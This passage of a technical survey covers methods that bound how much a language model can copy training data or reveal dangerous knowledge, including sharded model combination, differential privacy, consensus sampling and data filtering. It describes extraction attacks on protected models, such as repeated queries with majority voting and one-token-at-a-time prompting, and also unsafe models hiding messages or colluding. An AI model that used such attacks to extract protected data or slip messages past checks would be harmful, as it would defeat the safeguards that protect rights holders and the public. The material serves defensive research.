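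Even with a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, the bound on the probability of an exact copy is tiny, because a picture contains a lot of information. At the best published rate of about 2.5 bits for each of its 3,072 numbers, a typical CIFAR-10 picture has a probability of roughly 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the bound is still below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. This calculation doesn't cover near-copies, which are much more likely. The filter probably worked so well because the copies were easy to separate. When the researchers plotted the log ratios for the full model's outputs, they saw two distinct groups, and the higher one consisted entirely of copies.

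For text, they trained pairs of small language models on disjoint parts of C4, a large collection of web pages, and applied CP-Δ one token at a time. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and entropy measures the uncertainty of that prediction.

| Model size and version of CP-Δ | Loss before | Loss after | Average k per token | Share of the entropy, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
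| 125 million weights, lower probability | 3.87 | 3.78 | 0.508 | 13% |
| 125 million weights, square root | 3.87 | 3.70 | 0.166 | 4.5% |
| 350 million weights, lower probability | 3.20 | 3.16 | 0.228 | 7% |
| 350 million weights, square root | 3.20 | 3.13 | 0.058 | 1.7% |

The combined models predicted slightly better than their parts, perhaps because averaging two models cancels some of their errors. The table gives no units for the losses. The rest of the paper uses base-2 logarithms, but losses between 3 and 4 for such small models are probably in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The percentages are the same in either unit.

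Vyas and colleagues give a rough argument from these percentages that the chance of a copy still falls exponentially with the text's length. They assume that each token lowers a safe model's log-probability for the text by the full entropy, and that the combined model gains back only 7% of that. They concede that these assumptions won't hold strictly. The main problem is that they averaged k over random passages, most of which neither model had memorised. On a memorised passage, the two models disagree sharply and k is large.

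### How a near access-free model can still copy

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that this weakness can defeat the protection completely. The proof, based on an observation by Thomas Steinke, uses a deliberately bad training algorithm that trains an ordinary model and also stores every training document in a lookup table, filed under the document's ideas. Copyright protects how a work expresses its ideas but not the ideas themselves, so a user may freely enter a summary of a book's ideas as a prompt. If the summary matches an entry, the model returns the stored document. Otherwise, it answers like an ordinary model.

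Suppose we apply CP-Δ to this algorithm when a book c is in shard 1 and no other document has the same ideas. When a user types those ideas, q₁ returns the book with probability 1 and every other output with probability 0. The other model, q₂, has no matching entry in its table, so it answers normally and gives the book a tiny probability, such as 2⁻³⁰⁰. The lower of the two probabilities is 2⁻³⁰⁰ for the book and 0 for every other output. Rescaling raises the book's probability to 1, so the combined model outputs the book every time.

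This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their bound on k varies with the prompt. Here the overlap is 2⁻³⁰⁰, so k is 300 bits, and the event bound only limits the probability of copying to at most 2³⁰⁰ × 2⁻³⁰⁰ = 1. With CP-k, the same construction can produce a model that never finishes answering.

A fixed limit on k for all prompts would rule out this failure, but Cohen shows that it isn't enough either. In the proof, the safe model outputs random coin flips, so it copies nothing. The protected model does the same, except that when a user sends the number j, it biases the coin towards the j-th bit of the training data. With a limit of k bits, where k is below 1, the correct bit can have a probability of up to 2ᵏ/2, which is 53.6% for k = 0.1.

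A single answer reveals almost nothing, but a user can ask for the same bit many times and take the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 4,500 requests per bit would recover a 1,000-bit text with more than 99% probability. A smaller k only increases the number of requests needed, which grows polynomially with the length of the data and with 1/k. If k is 1 or more, the model can directly output k bits of the training data with each answer.

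NAF compares the models one answer at a time, and the allowance of k bits resets with each prompt. Cohen calls a training algorithm tainted if a single fixed procedure, given only the ideas of a work, can extract training data no matter what the dataset contains. A user who runs this procedure can't be at fault, since nobody could know the contents of every possible dataset. Both constructions are tainted but still satisfy a form of NAF.

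Neither resembles a model that a developer would train on purpose, and Cohen concedes that NAF may still give useful protection in many natural settings. But researchers have published practical attacks on protected image generators, and Cohen regards these attacks as strong evidence of weakness in CP-k.

### Clean rooms and differential privacy

Cohen proposes a definition that covers everything a user does with a model, including entering many prompts and editing the output afterward. He borrows the idea of a clean room from reverse engineering, where a team rebuilds a product from a description of what it does, without seeing the original, so any resemblance must have arisen independently.

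The definition compares two settings. In the real setting, the developer trains on the whole dataset, and the user uses the resulting model to produce something. In the clean room, the developer first removes a work c and everything derived from it, and the same user works with the model trained on the remaining data. A user is β-blameless if, for every c, the probability of producing something similar to c, or to any other work missing from the data, is at most β in the clean room. A training algorithm is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying anything in the real setting. Under a mild assumption about how many ways there are to express the same ideas, Cohen proves that no clean algorithm is tainted.

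Differential privacy can satisfy this definition. A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if adding or removing one document changes the probability of any set of resulting models by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each example's effect on the weights and adding random noise. The guarantee applies to the model itself, so it covers anything a user later does with the model, however many prompts they use.

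The proof also needs what Cohen calls a golden dataset, in which at most one document derives from any given copyrighted work. Moving to the clean room then removes at most one document, and the probability of copying that work can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ. Adding this up over the N copyrighted works represented in the data gives

κ = (N·e^ε + 1)·β + N·δ.

With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the total risk is about 30 million times β. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying, which requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A best-selling novelist who wants a risk of one in a billion needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Cohen's figures for these two cases, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, are about 300 and 30 times too large. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could reach a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, so the toast is borderline and the novelist should write without the model.

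The sum is pessimistic because it counts every work in the data, including those unrelated to what the user is writing. The conditions are a more serious obstacle. Cohen considers it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough for pretraining, but expects the approach to suit fine-tuning on tens of thousands of documents. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. As a practical rule, Cohen suggests that the model's provider should pay for infringement when the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts could establish in court whether it did.

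### CP-Fuse: remembering what came before

Other researchers kept the shards and tried to improve how the models are combined. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) identified a problem with applying CP-Δ one token at a time. Each step treats the two models equally, regardless of the earlier steps. If one model has memorised a passage, it puts nearly all its probability on each next token of that passage. This outweighs the other model's more evenly spread probabilities, so the output drifts towards the memorised passage token by token.

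CP-Fuse tracks how likely the text so far is under each of two models, and at every step it gives less weight to the model under which the text is more likely. If that is model 1, the next token either comes entirely from model 2 or is drawn so that, on average, the whole text becomes equally likely under both. A memorised passage can't meet this condition for long, because it is likely under only one of the models.

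Abad and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of models with 7 billion weights on 3,000 examples each, repeated 50 times so that the models would memorise them. The table gives the average length, in characters, of exact copies from the first shard in the worst 5% of cases.

| Model | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first shard | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| Trained only on the second shard | 43 | 42 | 26 |
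| CP-Δ, token by token (square root) | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |

The model that never saw the shard matches some of it by chance, and CP-Fuse's rate of matching is fairly close to that. Its code passed 47% of the tests in a set of programming problems, compared with 42% to 43% for the constituent models, and its stories were as fluent as theirs. However, the method assumes that no protected text is in both shards, and its balancing property is weaker than a limit on k because it holds only on average at each token.

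### SCP-Δr: ignoring most of what fine-tuning changed

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) describes attacks that prevent CP-Fuse from using the history. The attacker asks for a single token, adds it to the prompt and asks again. Each request begins with an empty history, so CP-Fuse has nothing to balance and behaves exactly like the square-root version of CP-Δ. The attacks exploit the gap Cohen had pointed out between protecting one answer and protecting a series of them.

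Segal and colleagues trace the weakness of CP-Δ to spikes, where a model puts most of its probability on one token. Suppose there are ten possible next tokens. Model q gives each of them 10%, while model p has memorised one and gives it 91%, leaving 1% for each of the others. Taking the lower probability for each token and rescaling gives the memorised token 53%, because p's spike leaves so little probability for the other tokens.

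Their remedy is to divide each probability by the model's typical probability, the geometric mean over all tokens. For p this mean is about 1.6%, so the memorised token scores 58 and each of the others scores 0.64. Under q every token scores 1. Taking the lower of the two scores for each token gives 1 for the memorised token and 0.64 for each of the others. After rescaling the scores so that they sum to 1, the memorised token has a probability of only 15%.

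Their full method, SCP-Δr, adds smoothing. For each constituent model, it keeps the fine-tuned relative probabilities for only the ten tokens where fine-tuning mattered most, and takes the rest from the model before fine-tuning. In the worst 1% of cases, k was at least 11.6 nats for CP-Δ, 0.98 with relative probabilities, and 0.004 with smoothing added. The last two figures are limits on ratios of relative probabilities, so they aren't directly comparable with the first. Converting them into limits on actual probabilities introduces another factor, which Segal and colleagues expect to be small for most prompts.

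They tested the methods on models with 7 billion weights, using invented names with ten-digit ID numbers and the same mathematics abstracts that Abad and colleagues used.

| Method | Complete ID numbers extracted | Tokens of training abstracts guessed correctly | Accuracy on new abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 73% | 84% | 47% |
| CP-Δ (lower probability) | 15% | 69% | 50% |
| CP-Fuse | 34% | 77% | 48% |
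| Relative probabilities only | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| SCP-Δr | under 0.1% | 46% | 50% |
| Unprotected model, on text it never saw | practically 0% | 38% | 47% |

SCP-Δr almost eliminated the extraction of ID numbers without lowering accuracy. It still leaked something about the abstracts, since an attacker guessed 46% of their tokens correctly, compared with 38% for a model that wasn't trained on them. Segal and colleagues present the method as a defence for fine-tuning and leave pretraining to future work. Smoothing relies on a base model that hasn't seen the sensitive data, which is easy to find when that data is added only during fine-tuning.

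### One safe model and a budget

A developer can avoid sharding by using a single safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines such a model with a stronger one trained on mixed data. At each token, the method moves from the safe model towards the stronger one as far as a KL divergence budget allows, and saves any unused budget for later tokens. The divergences add up over the text, so a budget of k per token keeps the total divergence from the safe model to at most k times the maximum length.

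Generating text with a safe model of 1.8 billion weights and a stronger model, Llama 3.1 70B, was only about 1.1 times slower than with Llama alone. Among settings that reduced copying by at least 75% of the gap between the two models, the best scored 0.53 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.20 for CP-Fuse and 0.09 for the safe model. The comparison disadvantages CP-Fuse, which is designed for two equally good models.

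The formal guarantee contributes little to these measured results. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, compares the budget with a work's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability under the safe model. If the budget is at least as large as the surprisal, the model can reproduce the work every time without violating the guarantee. Cohen's lookup table is an extreme case, with both at 300 bits.

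He et al. allow up to 200 tokens, so a budget of 3 nats per token, the setting that Vijayavallabh examines, comes to 600 nats. The median surprisal of 758 protected passages was 205 nats, and all of them fell below 600, so the bound does not rule out copying any of them. A budget of 0.5 nats per token does give some guarantee, but it still allows the model to reproduce a typical 50-token extract with a probability of up to 63%. At that setting, language models acting as judges found the output no better than the safe model's.

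Vijayavallabh proposes drawing n complete drafts from the safe model and serving the best one. A given text can be served only if it is among the drafts, so its probability is at most n times its probability in a single draft. Its log-probability therefore rises by at most log n, however long the answer is. With 64 drafts this limit is 6 bits, or 4.2 nats. The limits for separate answers add up, and for a typical 50-token extract the total stays below the extract's surprisal for 38 queries. But the method never uses the stronger model, so it can't help with a task the safe model can't do.

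### Does the law care?

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whose criticism Cohen quotes, object that NAF gets copyright law wrong. Someone who copied a work from its owner can't escape liability by showing they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. So if a model had access to a work, it is no defence to show what a model without access would have produced. Vyas and colleagues had left open whether courts would accept their approach.

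Cohen agrees that the defence fails. If an output resembles a training document, the developer had access to that document, and a hypothetical safe model doesn't change this. But a bound that makes similar outputs very unlikely also makes infringement very unlikely, however a court rules on access.

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran object more broadly that copyright can't be reduced to a mathematical condition of this kind. They argue that such conditions are too strict because they treat facts, ideas and fair use as protected, and too lenient when the same protected passage appears in many documents. Cohen accepts both points but considers leniency the more serious problem, because an overly strict condition still prevents copying, even if it wastes some useful material. A proof therefore has to deal with repeated passages above all. If a developer used the same mathematics for dangerous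 subjects, the legal dispute would disappear, but repeated passages would still be a problem.

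## Applying the proofs to dangerous knowledge

The inequality behind near access-freeness (NAF) limits how much likelier any set of outputs can be under the protected model than under a safe one. It isn't specific to copyright, so a developer could apply it to all texts that reveal a dangerous laboratory method, in whatever wording, and use a clean model as the safe one. The inequality would still hold, but it might give little protection, because the copyright version relies on works being long, rarely repeated and protected only in their wording.

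### Copyright leaves ideas free

Vyas and colleagues quote a passage of the US Copyright Act that denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation", which would include a laboratory protocol. A model that explains a protocol entirely in its own words therefore infringes nothing, but may still help someone cause harm. Accidental resemblance is not infringement under copyright law either, so two poets who independently write the same poem have not copied each other. NAF has the same exception because it compares a model's output with that of a clean model, which had no access to the protected material, and permits whatever the clean model works out for itself. But working out a dangerous method independently does not make it any less dangerous.

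Some copyright methods are designed to let facts through. Anchored Decoding, by He and colleagues, keeps a strong model close to a safe one while preserving factual accuracy. Most of the facts that the combination gained over the safe model presumably came from the strong one. If the subject were dangerous, letting those facts through would be a failure.

He and colleagues also measured how far the two models disagree at each token, using 180 openings of copyrighted books and 180 requests for biographies. The book openings led to more extreme disagreements, so the signal that reveals copying is weaker for facts. The researchers also suggest using the method for safety restrictions, but a developer would have to change what the method lets through.

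### One subject, many documents

If 1,000 documents cover a subject, using one more shard than there are copies would require 1,001 models, each trained on about 0.1% of the data. If the developer instead divided the documents randomly between two shards, both models would learn the subject, and taking the lower of their two probabilities would not suppress it. So the developer again depends on a classifier to gather the documents in one shard.

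Differential privacy has the same problem, because its guarantee weakens with each additional document. The factor of e^ε for one document becomes e^(mε) for m documents, and the small extra term δ grows to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((m−1)ε)). *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion weights, whose guarantee has ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The factor is about 7 for one sequence and about 22,000 for five. For thirteen sequences, roughly the length of one or two research papers, the extra term alone exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

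Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma will generally be able to provide a fact if many training sequences contain relevant information. Even this limited guarantee lowered the model's performance to about that of models trained without privacy guarantees roughly five years earlier.

### Short facts in long answers

A dangerous fact may contain far less information than the copied passages NAF was designed for. Picking the right option out of about a million equally likely ones takes only 20 bits, and a clean model would guess it one time in a million.

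Suppose a combined model may diverge from the clean model by up to 0.2 bits per token, slightly less than the average of 0.228 that Vyas and colleagues measured for their larger pair of language models. It may then diverge by up to 100 bits over a 500-token answer. The table shows the highest probability that the NAF bound permits.

| What the answer would reveal | Clean model's probability | Limit with 100 bits | Limit with 10 bits |
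|---|---|---|---|
| A 300-bit paragraph | 2⁻³⁰⁰ | 2⁻²⁰⁰ | 2⁻²⁹⁰ |
| A 120-bit set of instructions | 2⁻¹²⁰ | about 1 in a million | 2⁻¹¹⁰ |
| A 20-bit fact | about 1 in a million | no limit | about 1 in 1,000 |
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 in 2 | no limit | no limit |

The bound places no limit on the probability that the combined model reveals the 20-bit fact, though this doesn't mean the model will reveal it. The average of 0.2 bits is probably too optimistic as well, because the full and clean models' predictions differ most at the tokens that state the fact.

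Keeping the probability below 1 in 1,000 would require a budget of 10 bits for the whole answer, or 0.02 bits per token. The smallest budget that He and colleagues tried was 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens, or 29 bits in total, which is more than the fact contains. Such leakage is tolerable for copyright. Vyas and colleagues observe that leaking a few bits is unlikely to infringe, and that US law doesn't protect names or short phrases.

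### A bound that ignores the prompt

NAF also permits whatever the safe model would say in reply to the same prompt, so a user can weaken the protection by pasting the missing material into the prompt. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a guide model that is trained only on permitted topics and never sees the prompt. The method is meant to stop a health chatbot, for example, from giving advice on tax fraud.

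A general model L drafts an answer y to a prompt x, and the system compares the probability L(y|x) with G(y), the probability that the guide G assigns to the same text. The system accepts the draft if the log ratio of L(y|x) to G(y) is at most k bits per token, and abstains after T failed drafts. The probability that the system outputs a given answer y of N tokens is then at most 2^(kN) · T · G(y), whatever the prompt.

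In an example by Emde and colleagues, L gives every token a probability of 0.1, while G gives 0.05 to tokens in permitted text and 0.01 to tokens in forbidden text. The log ratio is 1 bit per token for permitted text and 3.3 bits for forbidden text, so a threshold of 2 bits separates them. A forbidden sentence of ten tokens has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under G, and with T = 1 the bound is about 10⁻¹⁴, which no jailbreak can raise.

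However, the bound applies to one exact sentence. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add it up over all forbidden outputs, so they estimate the worst case from a sample. They calculate that a service with ten requests a second needs a limit of about 10⁻⁹ to produce a given forbidden response no more than about once a year. If a dangerous fact has a million possible phrasings, each at that limit, the chance that a request reveals it could be as high as 1 in 1,000. An attacker who made every request could then succeed about every 100 seconds. The test may also reject answers to honest users, because the guide ignores the prompt and so assigns a low probability to an answer that quotes a user's own unusual document.

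### Consensus sampling

Consensus sampling, by Kalai and colleagues, limits the probability of an unsafe answer, and the limit doesn't grow with the answer's length. Each round draws an answer from one of the k models at random, so the chance of drawing a particular answer is the average of the probabilities that the k models give it. The procedure then accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. Each round therefore outputs the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest. There are at most R rounds, so the total probability is at most R times that average. For any set of unsafe answers, the probability of outputting one of them is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With R = 4 and clean models that guess a 20-bit fact one time in a million, the limit is about 4 in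 a million, whereas the 100-bit allowance gave no limit.

The argument applies separately to each set of unsafe answers, so the unsafe model can be a different one for each subject. Suppose a developer puts virology in one shard, cyberattacks in a second and chemical weapons in a third. For each subject, two of the three models were not trained on it, so s = 2 holds for all three subjects. It also holds for hidden flaws planted in a model, as long as no more than one of the three models has the flaw.

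The procedure's abstention rate depends on Z, which is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give an answer, summed over all possible answers. Each round fails with probability 1 − Z, and the procedure abstains if all R rounds fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R. If more than half the models are safe, Z is at least the safe models' overlap divided by s. With k = 3, s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, so the procedure abstains with probability at most 0.9^R.

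| Rounds (R) | Highest abstention rate | Risk, as a multiple of the two safest models' average | Information an unsafe model can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 1 bit |
| 10 | 35% | 10 | 3.5 bits |
| 22 | 10% | 22 | 4.5 bits |
| 44 | 1% | 44 | 5.5 bits |

The last column follows from another proof by Kalai and colleagues. They show that the procedure is equivalent to drawing R answers from the safe models and letting the unsafe model influence only which one to return, if any. That choice has R + 1 options, so it can convey at most log(R + 1) bits. Vijayavallabh's method of choosing among drafts has much the same limit, for the same reason.

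Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images, some containing secret messages. Two sources produced ordinary images with the generator Janus-Pro-7B. A third used the same generator but invisibly embedded an invented 20-digit credit card number in each image. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of these images. The researchers then ran consensus sampling with s = 2 on 30 prompts. The expected rates in the last column follow from the formula above.

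| Method | Returned a picture with a hidden number | Abstained | Expected abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture of the three sources | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Consensus, R = 1 | 0% | 37% | 50% |
| Consensus, R = 2 | 0% | 23% | 25% |
| Consensus, R = 3 | 0% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Consensus, R = 4 | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The fall to zero abstentions at R = 4 was partly luck, since about two of the 30 prompts should have ended in abstention. The test was also easy, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, while the third put all its probability on its own picture. Separately trained models would overlap much less.

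In another experiment, the sources produced random 64-bit strings, and one source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits in its output. Consensus sampling strongly suppressed long messages but did little to suppress the shortest, because an honest source produces a given one-bit message half the time by chance. Very short dangerous facts are hard to suppress for the same reason.

### Where the method breaks down

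Long answers are the main obstacle. An average of 0.228 bits per token corresponds to an overlap of about 85% between two models at each token, which multiplies out to an overlap of 2⁻¹¹⁴ over 500 tokens. This understates the overlap, because one model may favour a text at one token and the other may favour it at the next. But Kalai and colleagues agree that overlap may shrink exponentially with length, in which case the procedure almost always abstains. Adding rounds gives only limited help, because it also raises the risk bound. If two safe models out of three overlap by one part in a thousand, guaranteeing an answer 90% of the time takes about 4,600 rounds, and the risk bound grows by the same factor.

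Kalai and colleagues see more promise in short or tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. For longer outputs, they suggest steering all the models towards the output of a small, trusted model. Large models could give the small model short hints or check its finished answer. In a partition, a hint from the full model would need its own strict length limit, since a 20-bit hint could contain a 20-bit fact.

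Repeated queries also weaken the guarantee. With R = 4, an unsafe model can add at most 2.3 bits to each answer, so a user needs at least nine answers to collect 20 bits, but the theorem doesn't prevent a patient user from doing so. Cohen exploited the same kind of accumulation against NAF. The bound also assumes that users can't query the constituent models one at a time.

Kalai and colleagues also concede that the method may do little against jailbreaks, because some work on many models at once. This is probably less serious for a partition, whose clean models lack the dangerous knowledge, than for models that all have it and are trained to refuse. But if a classifier misses enough virology papers for all the models to learn the subject, they will give the same dangerous answer and the procedure will return it.

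### The price of agreement

The acceptance rule can't distinguish dangerous knowledge from any other knowledge that only one model has. Suppose each of three models gives the correct answer a probability of either 0.5, if it knows the subject, or one in a million, if it doesn't. With s = 2, the rule accepts that answer, once drawn, at these rates:

| Models that know the subject | Chance of accepting the correct answer |
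|---|---|
| Three | 100% |
| Two | 75% |
| One | about 6 in a million |

A rare disease described in only one shard would disappear from the answers just as virology does. In general, useful knowledge has to be in at least k − s + 1 models, and dangerous knowledge in at most k − s. With three models and s = 2, the developer must put every harmless document in at least two shards and every dangerous one in exactly one. Users lose a harmless paper if the developer files it as dangerous, and a dangerous subject that ends up in two shards passes 75% of the time.

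Kalai and colleagues regard this drawback as unavoidable, because a lone "genius" model might also be the malicious one. As a warning, they cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator approved by the US standards agency NIST, in which the National Security Agency turned out to have planted a backdoor. In a partition, the developer already knows which model has the dangerous knowledge, but still can't let that model's other unique knowledge through without a way to tell the two kinds apart.

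### Answering every time

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* tries to remove the abstentions. Its Reliable Consensus Sampling works like the original for R rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it takes up to s of the candidates that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities that the n models assign to it, then returns the candidate with the largest total.

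This adds a term to the risk bound equal to the chance that every round fails, (1 − Z)^R, times the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe. The paper treats the term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. That works if the models overlap well. But with Z = 0.0005 and R = 10, 99.5% of requests reach the fallback, which the original guarantee doesn't cover. At R = 1, the procedure returns its first draw whether or not it was accepted, so it is no safer than a plain mixture.

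The fallback works poorly with a partition. With three models and s = 2, it picks whichever of two rejected answers has the higher probability under any single model. On a dangerous question, the highest probability is likely to come from the model that was trained on the subject.

The paper's experiments used output probabilities from small Qwen models to simulate groups of safe and unsafe models, and ran each test 8,000 times. They recorded whether each answer came from a safe or an unsafe model, but did not assess the answer itself. The last column is what remains after subtracting the paper's figures for safe answers and abstentions.

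| Unsafe models in the group | Method | Answer from a safe model | No answer | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Original | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| A minority | Reliable | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Half | Original | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Half | Reliable | 81.5% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Colluding | Original | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Colluding | Reliable | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

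The paper reports a fivefold improvement in safety because it counts abstentions as failures. When a minority of the models were unsafe, 17% of the answers users received under the new method came from an unsafe model, compared with 28% under the original. But an abstention can't reveal dangerous knowledge, and the share of all requests answered by an unsafe model more than doubled under the new method.

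The paper's feedback step is less relevant to a partition, because a developer who has partitioned the data can look up which models trained on the subject. When somebody later judges an answer unsafe, the step finds the model that gave that answer the highest probability and excludes it from similar tasks. The step identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy.

### DOMBA: sharing knowledge with the users who may have it

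*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) addresses the drawback of requiring models to agree by giving each group of users its own pair of models. The method is meant for a company whose departments may not read one another's documents. Documents with the same permissions form an access level.

1. The developer assigns every access level to one of two halves of the data and trains a submodel on each half.
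2. For each level, the developer takes the submodel that never saw its documents and fine-tunes a copy on them.
3. When a user with that level asks a question, the system combines the fine-tuned copy with the other submodel, token by token, and favours the lower of their two scores.

Both models are now trained on the material the user is allowed to read, so their combination can output it. If any other secret appears in only one half of the data, only one model can learn it, and the combination suppresses it. A vetted virologist could receive a pair of models that were both trained on virology, while ordinary users receive a pair in which only one was.

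The scores are relative probabilities, which the same three researchers later used in SCP-Δr. They define a token's exposure as its relative probability under the combination divided by its relative probability under a submodel. They prove that taking the lower of the two submodels' scores keeps exposure at or below the square root of the submodels' average disagreement, and that no other way of combining the two could guarantee a lower limit. Taking the harmonic mean of the scores instead doubles the limit but gives slightly better text.

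Segal and colleagues tested DOMBA on 10,829 recipes for ten kinds of dish and 22,742 reviews of 50 films, treating each dish or film as an access level. They fine-tuned a model with 117 million weights that had been trained only on books, so it started with little knowledge of either subject. They measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They also ran an inference attack to tell secret ingredients or actors' names from decoys, where a score of 0.5 is chance. Finally, they planted a random phrase 30 times in each level's data. A score of 1 on this test means that the model rated the planted phrase no more likely than a typical random one, and each further point halves the number of random phrases rated more likely.

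| Model (recipes / reviews) | Perplexity on text the user may read | Inference attack | Planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 / 41.6 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 14.5 / 28.0 |
| Plain average of two submodels | 17.8 / 43.6 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 14.8 / 23.9 |
| Separate model for each level | 27.9 / 54.2 | not tested | not tested |
| DOMBA | 16.9 / 42.5 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 2.9 / 2.4 |

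DOMBA predicted permitted text nearly as well as the model trained on everything and removed most of the leakage. The highest exposure of any token was 4.69, compared with 1.3 × 10¹⁰ for plain averaging. But the limit applies only to single tokens. If each token in a ten-token secret reached that maximum, the secret's relative probability could increase by a factor of about five million, so the limit again becomes looser as secrets get longer.

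The separate models needed no security test because they never saw the other levels' documents. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues for this stricter rule, under which a fine-tuned model may learn only from documents that all its users are allowed to read. The rule gives a structural guarantee without any calculation of overlap, but in these tests it raised perplexity by 28% to 65% compared with DOMBA. As with the other fine-tuning methods, neither approach removes anything the base model already knows.

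DOMBA also requires access levels that share secrets to be in the same half. Levels linked by shared secrets, directly or through other levels, must therefore stay together, and the method works only if they form separate groups, none of them too large. Segal and colleagues expect most organisations to meet this condition because their documents cover diverse topics, but leave checking it to future work. Biology may not meet it. Virology shares methods with vaccine research, which shares methods with immunology and genetics, so keeping linked fields together could put most of biology in one half. Ordinary users would then lose much of the subject along with the dangerous part.

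## Experiments that leave dangerous data out of training

Every method for combining models relies on the clean model lacking the dangerous knowledge. The proofs don't establish this, so researchers test it by training two models that differ only in their data, one clean and one full, and comparing what they can do. O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion weights. Others have since tried different filters, subjects and model sizes.

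### Building a clean model and its twin

O'Brien and colleagues set out to remove what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning published biology that lies close to the knowledge behind biological weapons but is fairly harmless in itself. They had 24,453 research papers as examples of it, and built a filter with two stages:

1. A language model picked technical terms out of these papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 that were reasonably specific to the subject. A document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the training set. About 92% of documents passed this way.
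2. A small classifier scores the remaining documents, and the program drops any that score above a threshold.

The strong filter skips the second-stage classifier and drops every document that the term list flags. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weak filter uses the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed 5.0% of the documents.

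Much of the discarded text was probably harmless, since running both stages with the classifier's threshold at 50% removed only 0.9% of the main-phase documents. The researchers preferred to discard too much, and the term list alone flagged 98% of the relevant documents in a test set. Even using both stages throughout added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. For the models trained on filtered data, a little of the text was repeated to reach that total, so differences in scores can't come from the amount of training.

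### What a WMDP score measures

O'Brien and colleagues measured the missing knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 1,273 questions written by subject experts, each with four possible answers, on topics such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models given only the answer choices scored between 50% and 55%.

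The researchers therefore made two stricter versions of the test. One drops the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly without being shown the question. The other, called cloze, doesn't show the model the list of options. Instead, a program computes the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusts for the answer's length, and counts the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice.

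| Test | Full model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, stricter multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

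On the cloze version, the filtered models fell to about the level of guessing. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the full model's lead over guessing, which could be real knowledge or shortcuts that the screening missed. General ability hardly changed. The seven-point gain on LAMBADA has no obvious connection with virology, and two training runs can differ by several points for unintended reasons.

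A model can score badly on WMDP because it is small, has had little training on quiz questions or was trained to refuse, so a low score alone is little evidence of the filter's effect. The matching model trained on the full data shares these traits, so the gap between their scores measures the effect of removing the documents. O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filter had merely removed practice with multiple-choice questions by training the full and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 such exercises. Both gained about two points, and the gap stayed at nearly ten.

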